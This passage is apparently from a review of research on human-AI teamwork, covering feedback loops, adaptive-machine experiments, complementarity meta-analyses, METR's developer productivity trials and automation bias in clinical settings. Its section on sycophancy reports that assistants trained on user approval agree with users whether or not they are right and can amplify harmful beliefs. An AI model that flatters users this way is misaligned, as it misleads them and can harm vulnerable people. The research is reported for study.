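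The person and the AI system can settle into a stable agreement that is wrong. For example, a hospital may have only its doctors' diagnoses to train a model on, with no independent record of what was wrong with each patient. Once the model and the doctors agree, the hospital can't tell whether they are both right or both wrong.

To measure such a curve, Sühr and colleagues chose a task with a known best answer. Participants had three minutes to fill a knapsack with the most valuable combination of 18 items that stayed within a weight limit. The analysis included 1,289 of the 1,408 people who completed ten problems each. Some worked alone, and others saw suggestions from one of six models. The average value of each model's solutions ranged from 72 to 92 percent of the best possible value across the six models.

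People scored 90.9 percent alone, 89.4 percent with the worst model and 92.6 percent with the best. A company that started with the worst model, which scored 72 percent, would train the next one on decisions that scored 89.4 percent, and Sühr and colleagues estimate that the process would settle at about 92 percent. It would settle quickly because a 20-point difference between models changed people's scores by only about 3 points, so a model's shortfall shrinks to roughly a sixth in each round. In the bias example, the error instead grows by 5 percent each round. Participants in the knapsack study could do the task well without help, which limited how far a bad model could mislead them.

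Sühr and colleagues calculated this convergence but did not observe it. They trained all six models on optimal solutions, so no model learned from participants' answers. A model that had learned people's typical mistakes might be harder for people to correct. A model also doesn't necessarily reproduce the quality of its training data, since the Glickman and Sharot network became both more accurate and more biased than the data it learned from. The 92 percent estimate is also at the edge of the tested range. People improved on the best model by 0.5 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and nobody tested a better model.

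Participants could have done better still by always submitting the more valuable solution, their own or the model's. The screen showed both values, yet they sometimes submitted the worse one.

### Games with adaptive machines

Experimenters can observe a person and a machine repeatedly adapting to each other if the task is simple enough. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023), each participant moved a mouse or touched a screen to keep a bar as short as possible. The bar showed the participant's cost, which depended on their own action and on a hidden action by the machine. The machine adjusted its action to reduce a different cost.

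The example below uses the machine's cost function from the experiment, ½m² − hm + h², and an invented cost function for the person, (h − 1)² + m². For any h, the machine's cost is lowest when m equals h.

| The machine's response | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly approaches her action | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| Matches her action at once | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
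| Triples her action at once | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.025 |

If the machine adapts slowly, she treats m as fixed and sets h to 1. The machine ends up at 1 too. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can reduce its own cost by changing only its own action. If the machine matches her at once, she finds that a smaller h also reduces m, and her best choice is 0.5. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player leads, allowing for how the other will respond. In the last row, the machine overreacts to everything she does, so she does best by hardly moving. The machine's cost is then close to its minimum of zero and she is worse off, although she is still making her best choice.

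Chasnov and colleagues ran three experiments with 20 people each. The first varied how fast the machine adapted. The median actions shifted from the Nash equilibrium at the slowest speed to the Stackelberg equilibrium at the fastest, which favored the participants. In the second, the machine estimated how each person responded to it and chose its best reply, which also favored the participants. In the third, the machine slightly varied how strongly it reacted and moved toward the strengths that reduced its own cost. Over ten rounds, people's actions shifted toward the machine's optimum. The machine's final cost wasn't significantly above its minimum, but 20 people are too few to rule out a modest difference.

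Designers can also use this kind of algorithm to help the person. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) gave the person and the machine the same cost but showed it only to the person. In some trials, the machine's action moved with the person's, so she could pull it toward the point she preferred by moving away from her own best position. With the cost they used, she should pull it halfway. The machine starts the next round from there, so an error of 0.6 should fall to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.075. The machine's estimates converged much as predicted for 80 people in the simplest version and 60 in versions with more dimensions.

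These experiments show two-way adaptation with real people, but the experimenters chose the participants' goal and displayed it continuously. A writer has no on-screen measure of how good her paragraph is. In physical tasks, a machine can sometimes infer the goal from movement. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* describes a robot that estimates a person's cost function while helping her move her wrist. For one representative participant of the 20, the estimate settled in about 20 seconds.

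### Who adapted?

When the person and the AI system are both changing, it is hard to tell how much of the change comes from the person. Researchers encountered this problem in interfaces that let people control devices through muscle or brain signals. In these interfaces, a program called a decoder translates the signals into commands (Madduri, 2024, *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*). In experiments by Madduri and colleagues, people used forearm muscle signals to make a cursor follow a target while the decoder adapted to them.

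The decoder stayed fixed for a short period and then changed. For each period, the researchers used regression to estimate how the person's muscle signals depended on the positions of the target and cursor. They treated changes in this estimate as the person's adaptation. Waggoner (2026) argues in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* that the experiments show that the decoder's learning rate affects the joint behavior of person and machine, but don't isolate what the person learned.

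Suppose a person pushes with one unit of force per centimeter of error up to 2 cm, and no harder beyond that. If a poor decoder leaves errors of 4 cm, the regression estimates her response at 0.5 units per centimeter. When the decoder improves and the errors shrink to 1 cm, the estimate doubles to 1.0, even though she is following the same rule.

Conversely, Waggoner proves that the person can change while the estimates stay the same. His construction requires either that her changes cancel out within a period or that the measured positions vary together, so it shows that the estimates can mislead but not how often they do. His remedy is to make random changes to the decoder, independent of the person's behavior. Huang and Vishnoi's random probe tasks serve a similar purpose.

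### Safety as a game

An AI system's designers could also plan for how people will respond. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) gives the example of a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. Telling the child to get a bowl seems harmless, but the child may later put a metal bowl in the microwave. The safe answer is to tell the child to get a microwave-safe bowl at the start. Checking each answer by itself can miss the danger, because whether an answer is safe depends on what the person does next.

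Bajcsy and Fisac treat the conversation as a game between the AI system and an imaginary opponent who controls the person's actions. The opponent always chooses the most harmful action from a set that the designers consider possible. A situation counts as safe if the system can still avoid harm whatever the opponent does. If the set contains every conceivable action, the system can hardly say anything useful, but if it leaves out reckless actions, the system offers no protection against them.

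A system that always played this game would be overcautious, so Bajcsy and Fisac propose a safety filter that intervenes only when necessary. It has a fallback policy, a monitor that checks whether the fallback would still work after the next action, and a rule for replacing actions that fail the check. For example, a car moving at 30 meters per second needs 75 meters to stop if it can brake at 6 meters per second squared. The filter lets the car keep its speed if it would still have at least 75 meters in which to stop after the next action, and brakes otherwise.

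They prove that if the system starts in a state that the monitor correctly rates as safe, and the person stays within the assumed set, the system never enters a state that it classifies as harmful. This guarantee depends on how accurately the system models the person. It doesn't cover harm that the system fails to recognize, and gradual harm is hard to classify because, for example, a bias that grows by 5 percent a round has no obvious point at which it becomes a failure.

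Bajcsy and Fisac present the filter for chatbots as a technical roadmap. Their evidence that a language model could recognize harmful states is anecdotal. GPT-4 identified a metal bowl in a microwave as a hazard and pointed out possible dangers in a conversation about making popcorn. They wrote that engineers had so far built safety filters only for physical systems, whose positions and speeds are easier to describe than a conversation.

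### Assistants that agree too readily

When developers train an assistant on users' approval, approval becomes the reference of the training loop. If users prefer answers that agree with them, training favors agreement whether or not the user is right. Researchers call the resulting behavior sycophancy. If users chose the agreeing answer only 53 percent of the time and the answers differed in no other way, a system that maximized approval would agree every time. The neural network trained on random labels likewise turned a 3-point imbalance into a uniform answer.

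*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarizes experiments on users that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026. They found that sycophantic answers were common across leading models. These answers could make people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts with others, and could also make them trust and prefer the AI system more.

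In the simple trust equation, trust falls when the system performs worse than expected. This correction may fail with a sycophantic assistant, because a user who has just been told she was right in a quarrel has no reason to think the answer was bad. Her greater trust gives her a reason to return with the next quarrel, and her approval can become training data for the next model. The findings on users support the first of these steps, but they don't show that the next model becomes more agreeable as a result. Cheng and colleagues also report greater dependence, but trust and preference alone don't show that users would perform worse without the assistant.

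Sycophancy can also form a loop without any retraining, because a chatbot's replies depend on what the user has already written in the conversation. If she states a suspicion and the chatbot agrees, she may state it more firmly, which gives the chatbot a firmer statement to agree with. Dohnány et al. call this kind of process bidirectional belief amplification. They argue that in long conversations it can strengthen harmful beliefs in vulnerable users and increase their isolation, and in extreme cases contribute to psychiatric illness.

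Their paper makes an argument but doesn't report an experiment. Researchers could test the mechanism with milder beliefs by randomly assigning people to a chatbot that sees either the whole conversation or only the latest message, then measuring how strongly they hold the belief after each exchange. If the loop matters, beliefs should strengthen more in the group whose chatbot sees the whole conversation.

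## Experiments on whether the pair outperforms either alone

In the feedback models, a person and an AI system can help or harm each other, and only experiments can show which happens. Woods's test is that the pair should outperform either one alone. Applying it requires measuring the person alone, the AI system alone, and both together on the same cases.

Many experiments compare a person working with an AI system only to the person working alone. If the pair does better, the AI system has helped the person, and an employer may not need to know more if the law requires a human decision. But this result doesn't show complementarity, which requires the pair to beat the AI system alone as well. If the AI system could do the job by itself and the pair doesn't beat it, the employer would do at least as well without the person.

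Time and effort matter as well as quality. A pair might match the quality of the person's work alone in half the time, or gain one point of accuracy with twice the effort. Comparing only accuracy would not show the time saved or the extra effort.

### One hundred cases

Suppose a fact-checker has to decide whether each of 100 claims is true or false. Working alone, she gets 80 right and the AI system gets 88 right. She then sees the AI system's answers and makes her final decisions.

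| Before she sees the advice | Claims | Right after she sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 72 | 72 |
| Only the fact-checker is right | 8 | 3 |
| Only the AI system is right | 16 | 11 |
| Both are wrong | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 86 |

The pair scores 86, 6 more than the fact-checker alone but 2 fewer than the AI system alone. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would score 96, missing only the four claims that both get wrong.

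Schemmer and colleagues describe this behavior with two rates, whose formulas appear in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024). Relative AI reliance is how often the person switches to the right answer when she was wrong and the AI system is right, here 11/16, or 69 percent. Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps her right answer when the AI system is wrong, here 3/8, or 38 percent.

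Compared with always following the AI system, she gets three more claims right by keeping her own right answers but five more wrong by rejecting good advice. If she still kept only three of her eight right answers, she would have to accept at least 14 of the 16 useful corrections to beat the AI system.

Raising either relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance often lowers the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people accepted more good advice when explanations included examples, which increased relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on features of the case. They also accepted more bad advice, which reduced relative self-reliance by somewhere between 1 and 25 percent compared with no explanation.

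A score can therefore improve without better judgement. If the fact-checker followed the AI system every time they disagreed, she would score 88 instead of 86 without recognizing a single error. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance (accepting right advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7 percent of the time with explanations and 40.0 percent without them, so there is no sign that the explanations helped them catch errors.

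One hundred cases are also too few to tell whether this pair is worse than the AI system. The two differ on only eight claims, and a split of five to three could easily be luck. With 1,000 independent cases and the same proportions, the split would be 50 to 30, which would rarely happen by chance. Cases in which the AI system is wrong and the person is right are especially scarce, so some researchers plant AI errors to get more of them.

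With true-or-false claims, the pair can only choose between the two answers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that a person and an AI system choosing among several categories can settle on one that neither had proposed, so the pair can sometimes do better than perfect selection between their initial answers would allow.

### Relying too much or on the wrong cases

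The fact-checker's results suggest that she relies on the AI system too little, since she would score higher if she always followed it. But in five cases she replaced her own correct answer with the system's wrong one, which suggests that she relies on it too much.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, resolve this by separating how often a person follows the AI system from how well she chooses when to follow it. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which she follows the AI system. The fact-checker does so in 16 of 24 disagreements, 11 times rightly and 5 times wrongly. They then compare the person with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the same information and knows how often the person and the AI system are each right in similar cases.

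Suppose 10 of the 24 disagreements are about local news, where the fact-checker is right 6 times, and the other 14 are about national news, where the AI system is right 12 times. The rational decision-maker would follow the fact-checker on local news and the AI system on national news, getting 18 of the disagreements right, for a total of 90.

Guo and colleagues also calculate the best score for someone who follows the AI system exactly as often as the real person does. To follow it 16 times, the rational decision-maker would accept its answer on all 14 national claims and two of the local ones, for an expected total of 89.6.

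| Decision-maker | Score |
|---|---|
| Always follows the better of the two | 88 |
| Rational, free to choose how often to follow the AI system | 90 |
| Rational, but follows it 16 times | 89.6 |
| The fact-checker | 86 |

The difference between 90 and 89.6 is the reliance loss, caused by following the AI system slightly too often. The remaining 3.6 points are the discrimination loss, caused by following it on the wrong claims. Telling the fact-checker to trust the AI system less would address only a tenth of the loss, so she needs to know that the system is weak on local news.

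Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the maximum gain a rational decision-maker could achieve over the human or the AI alone, whichever is better. This maximum is only 2 points in the example. If it is close to zero, the experiment can hardly show complementarity, however well people decide.

In an experiment by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. A reanalysis found that the AI system was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from their answers. It also found that people did better when they saw the AI system's accuracy than when they saw a heatmap of the words behind its answer because they were better at choosing when to follow the advice. The reliance loss was similar in both cases.

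Bansal and colleagues had avoided the problem by using an AI system about as accurate as their participants. On questions from a law school admission test, the pairs outperformed both the person and the AI system alone, but explanations did not improve performance further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI system too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI system more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

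In a third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI system's prediction immediately, and others had to make their own first. Those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have helped people rely on the AI system about as often as they should, but it doesn't seem to have helped them recognize when the system was wrong.

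The size of the discrimination loss depends on what the rational decision-maker could have known. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treated the outcome of each observed case as predictable from its details. In the fact-checking example, this would raise the rational score from 90 to 96 and the discrimination loss from 3.6 to 10 points. No real person could recover most of that loss. They report that a more cautious method, which groups similar cases, supports the same conclusions.

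### The 2024 meta-analysis

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that reported scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the pair. Because the experiments used different measures, they expressed each difference in standard deviations, so a value of 0.5 means the pair did better by half the usual spread between scores.

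| Comparison | Average difference | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair and person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair and the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, when the person is better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, when the AI system is better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

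On average, people did better with AI systems than without them, but the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. The fact-checker's score of 86 is a typical outcome.

Pairs did better at creation tasks, such as writing or making images, than at decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options. Only 34 of the results came from creation tasks, and their average gain could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks let the person supply the idea while the AI system fills in routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI system each made a complete decision, and the person then chose between them. Only three experiments assigned them separate subtasks in advance, and the average gain of 0.22 in those experiments is far too uncertain to show that dividing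 the work helps.

Choosing the better of the person and the AI system after the experiment also makes the pair look somewhat worse than it is. Suppose the person, the AI system and the pair all have a true accuracy of 80 percent, and the measurements for the person and the AI system are each typically off by 3 points. The higher of those two measurements will average 81.7 percent, so the pair will look 1.7 points worse on average. This bias is largest when the person and the AI system are about equally good, so it is unlikely to explain the large loss when the AI system is clearly better.

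### When the AI system becomes better than the person

Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study that used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI system that was 73 percent accurate on each. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI system, which was worse than the AI system alone. On images of birds, they scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI system, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI system.

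A rough calculation supports this. Assuming that errors were independent and each question had two possible answers, people chose correctly in about 60 percent of their disagreements with the AI system about reviews, but needed more than about 69 percent to beat the AI system alone. They chose correctly in about 86 percent of their disagreements about birds, and needed more than about 61 percent to beat their own solo score.

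The table below uses the same calculation to show what happens as an AI system improves. It assumes that a person scores 80 out of 100 alone and that her errors are independent of the AI system's.

| AI system alone | Only the person is right | Only the AI system is right | Disagreements she must judge correctly to match the better of the two | Most the pair can gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 24 | 14 | 63 percent | 14 |
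| 80 | 16 | 16 | 50 percent | 16 |
| 88 | 9.6 | 17.6 | 65 percent | 9.6 |
| 95 | 4 | 19 | 83 percent | 4 |
| 99 | 0.8 | 19.8 | 96 percent | 0.8 |

A person and an AI system can most easily outperform either alone when they are equally accurate, because the person then only has to choose correctly more than half the time when they disagree. Once the AI system is more accurate than she is, she has to choose correctly more often, and the possible gain is smaller. If the system were 99 percent accurate, she would have to find the one disagreement in 25 in which she is right, and each mistaken objection would replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

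She can still help at that stage if she can identify a kind of case that the AI system handles poorly and leave the rest to it. But if she reviews every answer and overrides those that look wrong, she will probably make the results worse, unless she is very good at recognizing its errors.

It is also optimistic to assume that errors are independent. If the person and the AI system make mistakes on the same cases, the person can catch fewer of the system's errors. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) (a different team from the one that developed the reliance framework) argue that once errors overlap too much, no rule that combines the two answers and their stated confidence can outperform the better of the person and the AI system alone. The argument doesn't cover discussions in which the person and the AI system arrive at a new answer.

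### Results with generative AI

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis mostly used classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, and that their results may not apply to work with current language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI only, combining 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set.

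Pairs again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person and the AI alone, by 0.35. That shortfall is larger than the 2024 figure of 0.23, but this doesn't show that complementarity has become rarer, because the intervals overlap and the experiments differ.

It also comes from only the 171 results, from 54 experiments, that could be compared with the AI system alone, whereas the comparison with people used 451 experiments. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the loss from 0.35 to 0.20, which was still statistically significant.

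People benefited most from AI systems that were stronger than they were. This fits the fact-checking example, where the person has the most to gain from a system she is unlikely to improve on. Pairs that divided the work also did better, compared with both the person alone and the better of the two alone. Explanations were associated with greater benefits over the person alone, though the 2024 analysis had found no clear effect. Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for the many comparisons they made, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways, so they treat these associations as hypotheses.

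AI agents did almost all the work of the 2026 analysis, including reading the papers and extracting the numbers. A second agent, built on a model from a different company, agreed with 90 percent of the screening decisions it rechecked and 83 percent of the decisions on full papers. It found no wrong numbers in 30 papers. The researchers also checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, and they call for larger independent checks. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, many of the models it covers were out of date by the time it appeared.

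In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) show in more detail why gains are small when the AI system is stronger. They gave the same questions to more than 420 people and to GPT-5-mini, a small language model from 2025. The questions covered science, factual knowledge, long texts and spotting deception. On the test questions, the model was right 68.9 percent of the time, compared with 49.9 percent for the majority answer of small groups of people.

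A program then chose between the human and AI answers according to how confident each was, which raised accuracy to only 69.3 percent. The people were right and the model wrong on just 8.9 percent of questions, so even perfect selection would have reached only about 78 percent. The program found few of those questions because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

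Xu and colleagues next looked at the questions where the model's confidence was lowest. When people saw the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent. The model alone scored 37.7 percent, a difference of less than one question out of 122. People's accuracy improved by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. As in the experiments on explanations, people mainly got better at accepting the model's right answers.

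Xu and colleagues also tried dividing the work. The model split each question into parts, and people answered the parts where the model's confidence was lowest. Accuracy rose by 25 points on long texts and 10 points on factual questions, but didn't change on deception. They suspect that the parts of a conversation reveal its topic but not whether someone in it is being deceptive. The gains look promising, but each was measured on at most about 30 questions.

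### Software developers with and without AI

Tests of accuracy on short questions don't measure how long work takes, which matters more in many paid jobs. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measured this in a randomized experiment reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin toss decided whether AI was allowed for most of them. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

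The developers defined the tasks before the coin toss, so splitting one task into several or producing longer code with AI could not make them look more productive. They reported how long each task took and usually recorded their screens.

Developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when AI was allowed, with a 95 percent interval from 2 to 39 percent. For a task that takes an hour without AI, their beliefs and the measured result compare as follows.

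| | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterward | 48 minutes |
| Measured | 71 minutes |

The developers could predict fairly well which tasks would take long, but they misjudged the effect of AI, even after months of using it. In the trust loop, their impression of how much time AI saved them was the sensor, and it had the wrong sign. Among tasks where AI was allowed and the researchers had labeled recordings, the developers used it on about 84 percent, though they were free not to.

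In the recordings, developers using the AI system spent less time writing code and looking for information, and more time prompting, waiting, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. They also had knowledge of their projects that the system lacked, which probably limited how much it could contribute.

Becker and colleagues found no sign that the extra time led to better code, since the quality looked similar and reviewers' requests took about as long to address. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort. A person could reasonably prefer an easier 71 minutes to a harder 60, but the experiment didn't measure effort well enough to show whether the developers made that choice.

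The experiment compares developers with and without AI but doesn't measure AI alone. Developers were no faster with AI than without it, which is enough to rule out complementarity in speed for these developers and tools. The experiment provides little evidence about beginners, unfamiliar code or later models.

### The 2026 follow-up

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had been in the original study, tasks took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

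METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task took.

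The missing tasks can hide AI's benefit entirely. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take ten hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours alone but two with AI. AI cuts her total from 110 hours to 92, or about 16 percent. If she keeps the tenth task out of the experiment, the measured effect is zero.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low and that developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an independent reanalysis, found speedups from 5 to 25 percent depending on the task and developer. It also estimated an overall speedup of 20 percent after adjusting for missing tasks and developers, but used values deliberately chosen to favor large speedups.

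Measuring only the time to finish a task can also miss problems that appear later or affect other people. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual output had risen, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than output. These figures come from a vendor and have no randomized comparison group, so other changes at the same companies may explain part of the increase.

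For its next experiments, METR is considering shorter, better-paid sessions, fixed tasks that developers can't withhold, and assigning each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. The last design would also prevent developers from withholding individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join because half would have to give up AI.

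## Experiments in which the AI system errs or fails

An AI system that is usually right can raise a person's average score even if she does much worse whenever it is wrong. To measure that loss, experimenters plant wrong advice among right advice or switch the system off mid-task, then record whether and how quickly the person notices and how well she recovers. She can make an error of omission, missing a problem because the system did not point it out, or an error of commission, following wrong advice.

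*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) uses a typical design. Each of 35 participants judged 12 trauma cases. Three cases came without AI support, three with information from a simulated AI system, and six with that information plus recommendations on blood transfusion and brain surgery. Three of the 12 recommendations each participant saw were deliberately wrong, so the researchers knew in advance which decisions to examine.

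Researchers need to look separately at decisions made with right and wrong advice, as an invented example shows. A person working alone gets 80 percent of cases right. With an AI aid, she gets 90 percent right when its advice is right and 50 percent when its advice is wrong.

| Advice | Share of cases | Alone | With the aid | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90 percent | 80 | 90 | +10 |
| Wrong | 10 percent | 80 | 50 | −30 |
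| All cases | 100 percent | 80 | 86 | +6 |

The last row is correct, but it doesn't show that she does 30 points worse with the aid in one case out of ten. A short test might miss the problem. If the advice is wrong 1 percent of the time, 20 randomly chosen cases have an 82 percent chance of including no wrong advice.

An experiment that measures the effect of wrong AI advice has to compare people's scores with and without the advice on the same cases. AI systems often fail on cases that people also find hard, so using people's overall unaided score as the baseline would attribute to the advice mistakes they would have made anyway.

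### Taking over from failed automation

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) automated decisions in a navigation task with an expert system, then studied how people performed when it failed and they had to make the decisions themselves. The more of the decision-making the system had done, the worse people performed after the failure and the less they knew about the current situation. The operators Bainbridge described lost both their skill and their awareness of what the process was doing. Skill has little time to fade in a short experiment, so reduced awareness is the more likely cause here.

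Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review connects complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly treated separately. Complacency is checking automation too little, and it appears mainly when other tasks compete for the person's attention. Automation bias is giving automated advice too much weight. They argue that attention plays a part in both, and that experts are as well as novices are susceptible. *Black Box Warning* quotes a similar explanation from Linda Skitka and colleagues, who thought that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information. Driving research also points to attention. According to *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), drivers who turn to other tasks while the car drives itself know less about the traffic around them than drivers steering by hand.

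Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) asked whether performance drops more when automation fails if the degree of automation is higher. They combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. In their scheme, automation can gather information, analyze it, choose an action or carry it out. In a hospital, for example, a machine might flag an abnormal symptom, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or run the infusion pump. Automating a later stage counts as more automation, and so does automating more of the work within a stage.

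They measured the relationship with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. Tau is 1 if performance always rises with automation and −1 if it always falls.

| Measure | All experiments | Experiments that moved from analysis to choosing an action |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 | +0.68 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | −0.34 | −0.90 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 | not reported |

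The "lumberjack effect" described in the National Academies' review is a trade-off in which more automation improves routine performance but worsens human performance when the automation fails. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that this harm is greatest once the machine starts choosing the action.

The −0.90 makes the evidence for that boundary look stronger than it is. Only nine experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and apparently just two of them crossed the boundary, both by members of the same research team. Of the nine, five found worse performance with more automation and four did not. Tau also doesn't measure the size of a loss, since a drop of 2 points and a drop of 40 can produce the same ranking, so a hospital can't use the results to judge whether the routine benefit is worth the risk. More broadly, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such experiments to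 predict performance in complex workplaces, where they consider behavior essentially unpredictable.

### Nurses with a misleading warning tool

Engineers at Ohio State University have been developing Joint Activity Testing since 2020. The method measures how well people and an AI system do together, with separate results for cases where the system performs well, moderately well or badly. David Woods, one of the developers, analyzed the risks of advisory systems in 1985.

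In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) describe a test with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated how concerned they were about the patient. Good performance meant high concern for patients who went on to have an emergency and low concern for the others. Everyone saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI system's estimate of the percentage chance of an emergency, its annotations on the relevant data, both, or neither.

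Participants did 53 to 67 percent better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96 to 120 percent worse with the most misleading ones. A score can fall by more than 100 percent if it measures a difference, such as how much more concern people show for emergencies than for other patients. If that difference drops from 4 points to −0.4, it has fallen by 110 percent, and people now show more concern for the other patients. This would fit the finding that participants given misleading predictions consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

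The algorithm struggled with some cases that participants handled easily on their own, so each might have compensated for the other's weaknesses. But participants lost their advantage on these cases when they saw the algorithm's misleading predictions. Annotations did little to prevent this, even where the data did not support the prediction. Rayo says in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) that the prediction, a solid red bar on the screen, overwhelmed whatever effect the annotations had.

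The comparison with unaided performance makes this strong evidence of harm on the misleading cases. But the percentages describe the best and worst predictions, so they don't show how nurses would perform over an ordinary week. Nearly all the participants were students, although the analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience.

### Planted errors in language-model advice

Language models give advice in fluent sentences, which could make errors harder to spot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critically evaluating its output. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate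 errors into three of the six recommendations.

Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given a set containing errors scored 73.3 percent, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95 percent interval 8 to 20). If each error affected only its own case, the loss on the three cases with errors was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT at all.

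According to its registration, *Trust or Verify?*, the trial aimed to measure the extent of automation bias. But both groups received advice, so the 14-point difference combines the harm of flawed advice with the benefit of good advice. If unaided physicians would have scored 85, the flawed advice did 14 points of harm. If they would have scored 71, it did no net harm, and the whole difference is the benefit that good advice would have brought. The trial also had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect without removing it.

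Wrong advice can be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI support lowered accuracy below the unaided baseline.

The largest losses in accuracy occurred in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 percent when the suggestion was right to 19.8 percent when it was wrong. The drop was smaller among very experienced radiologists, from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

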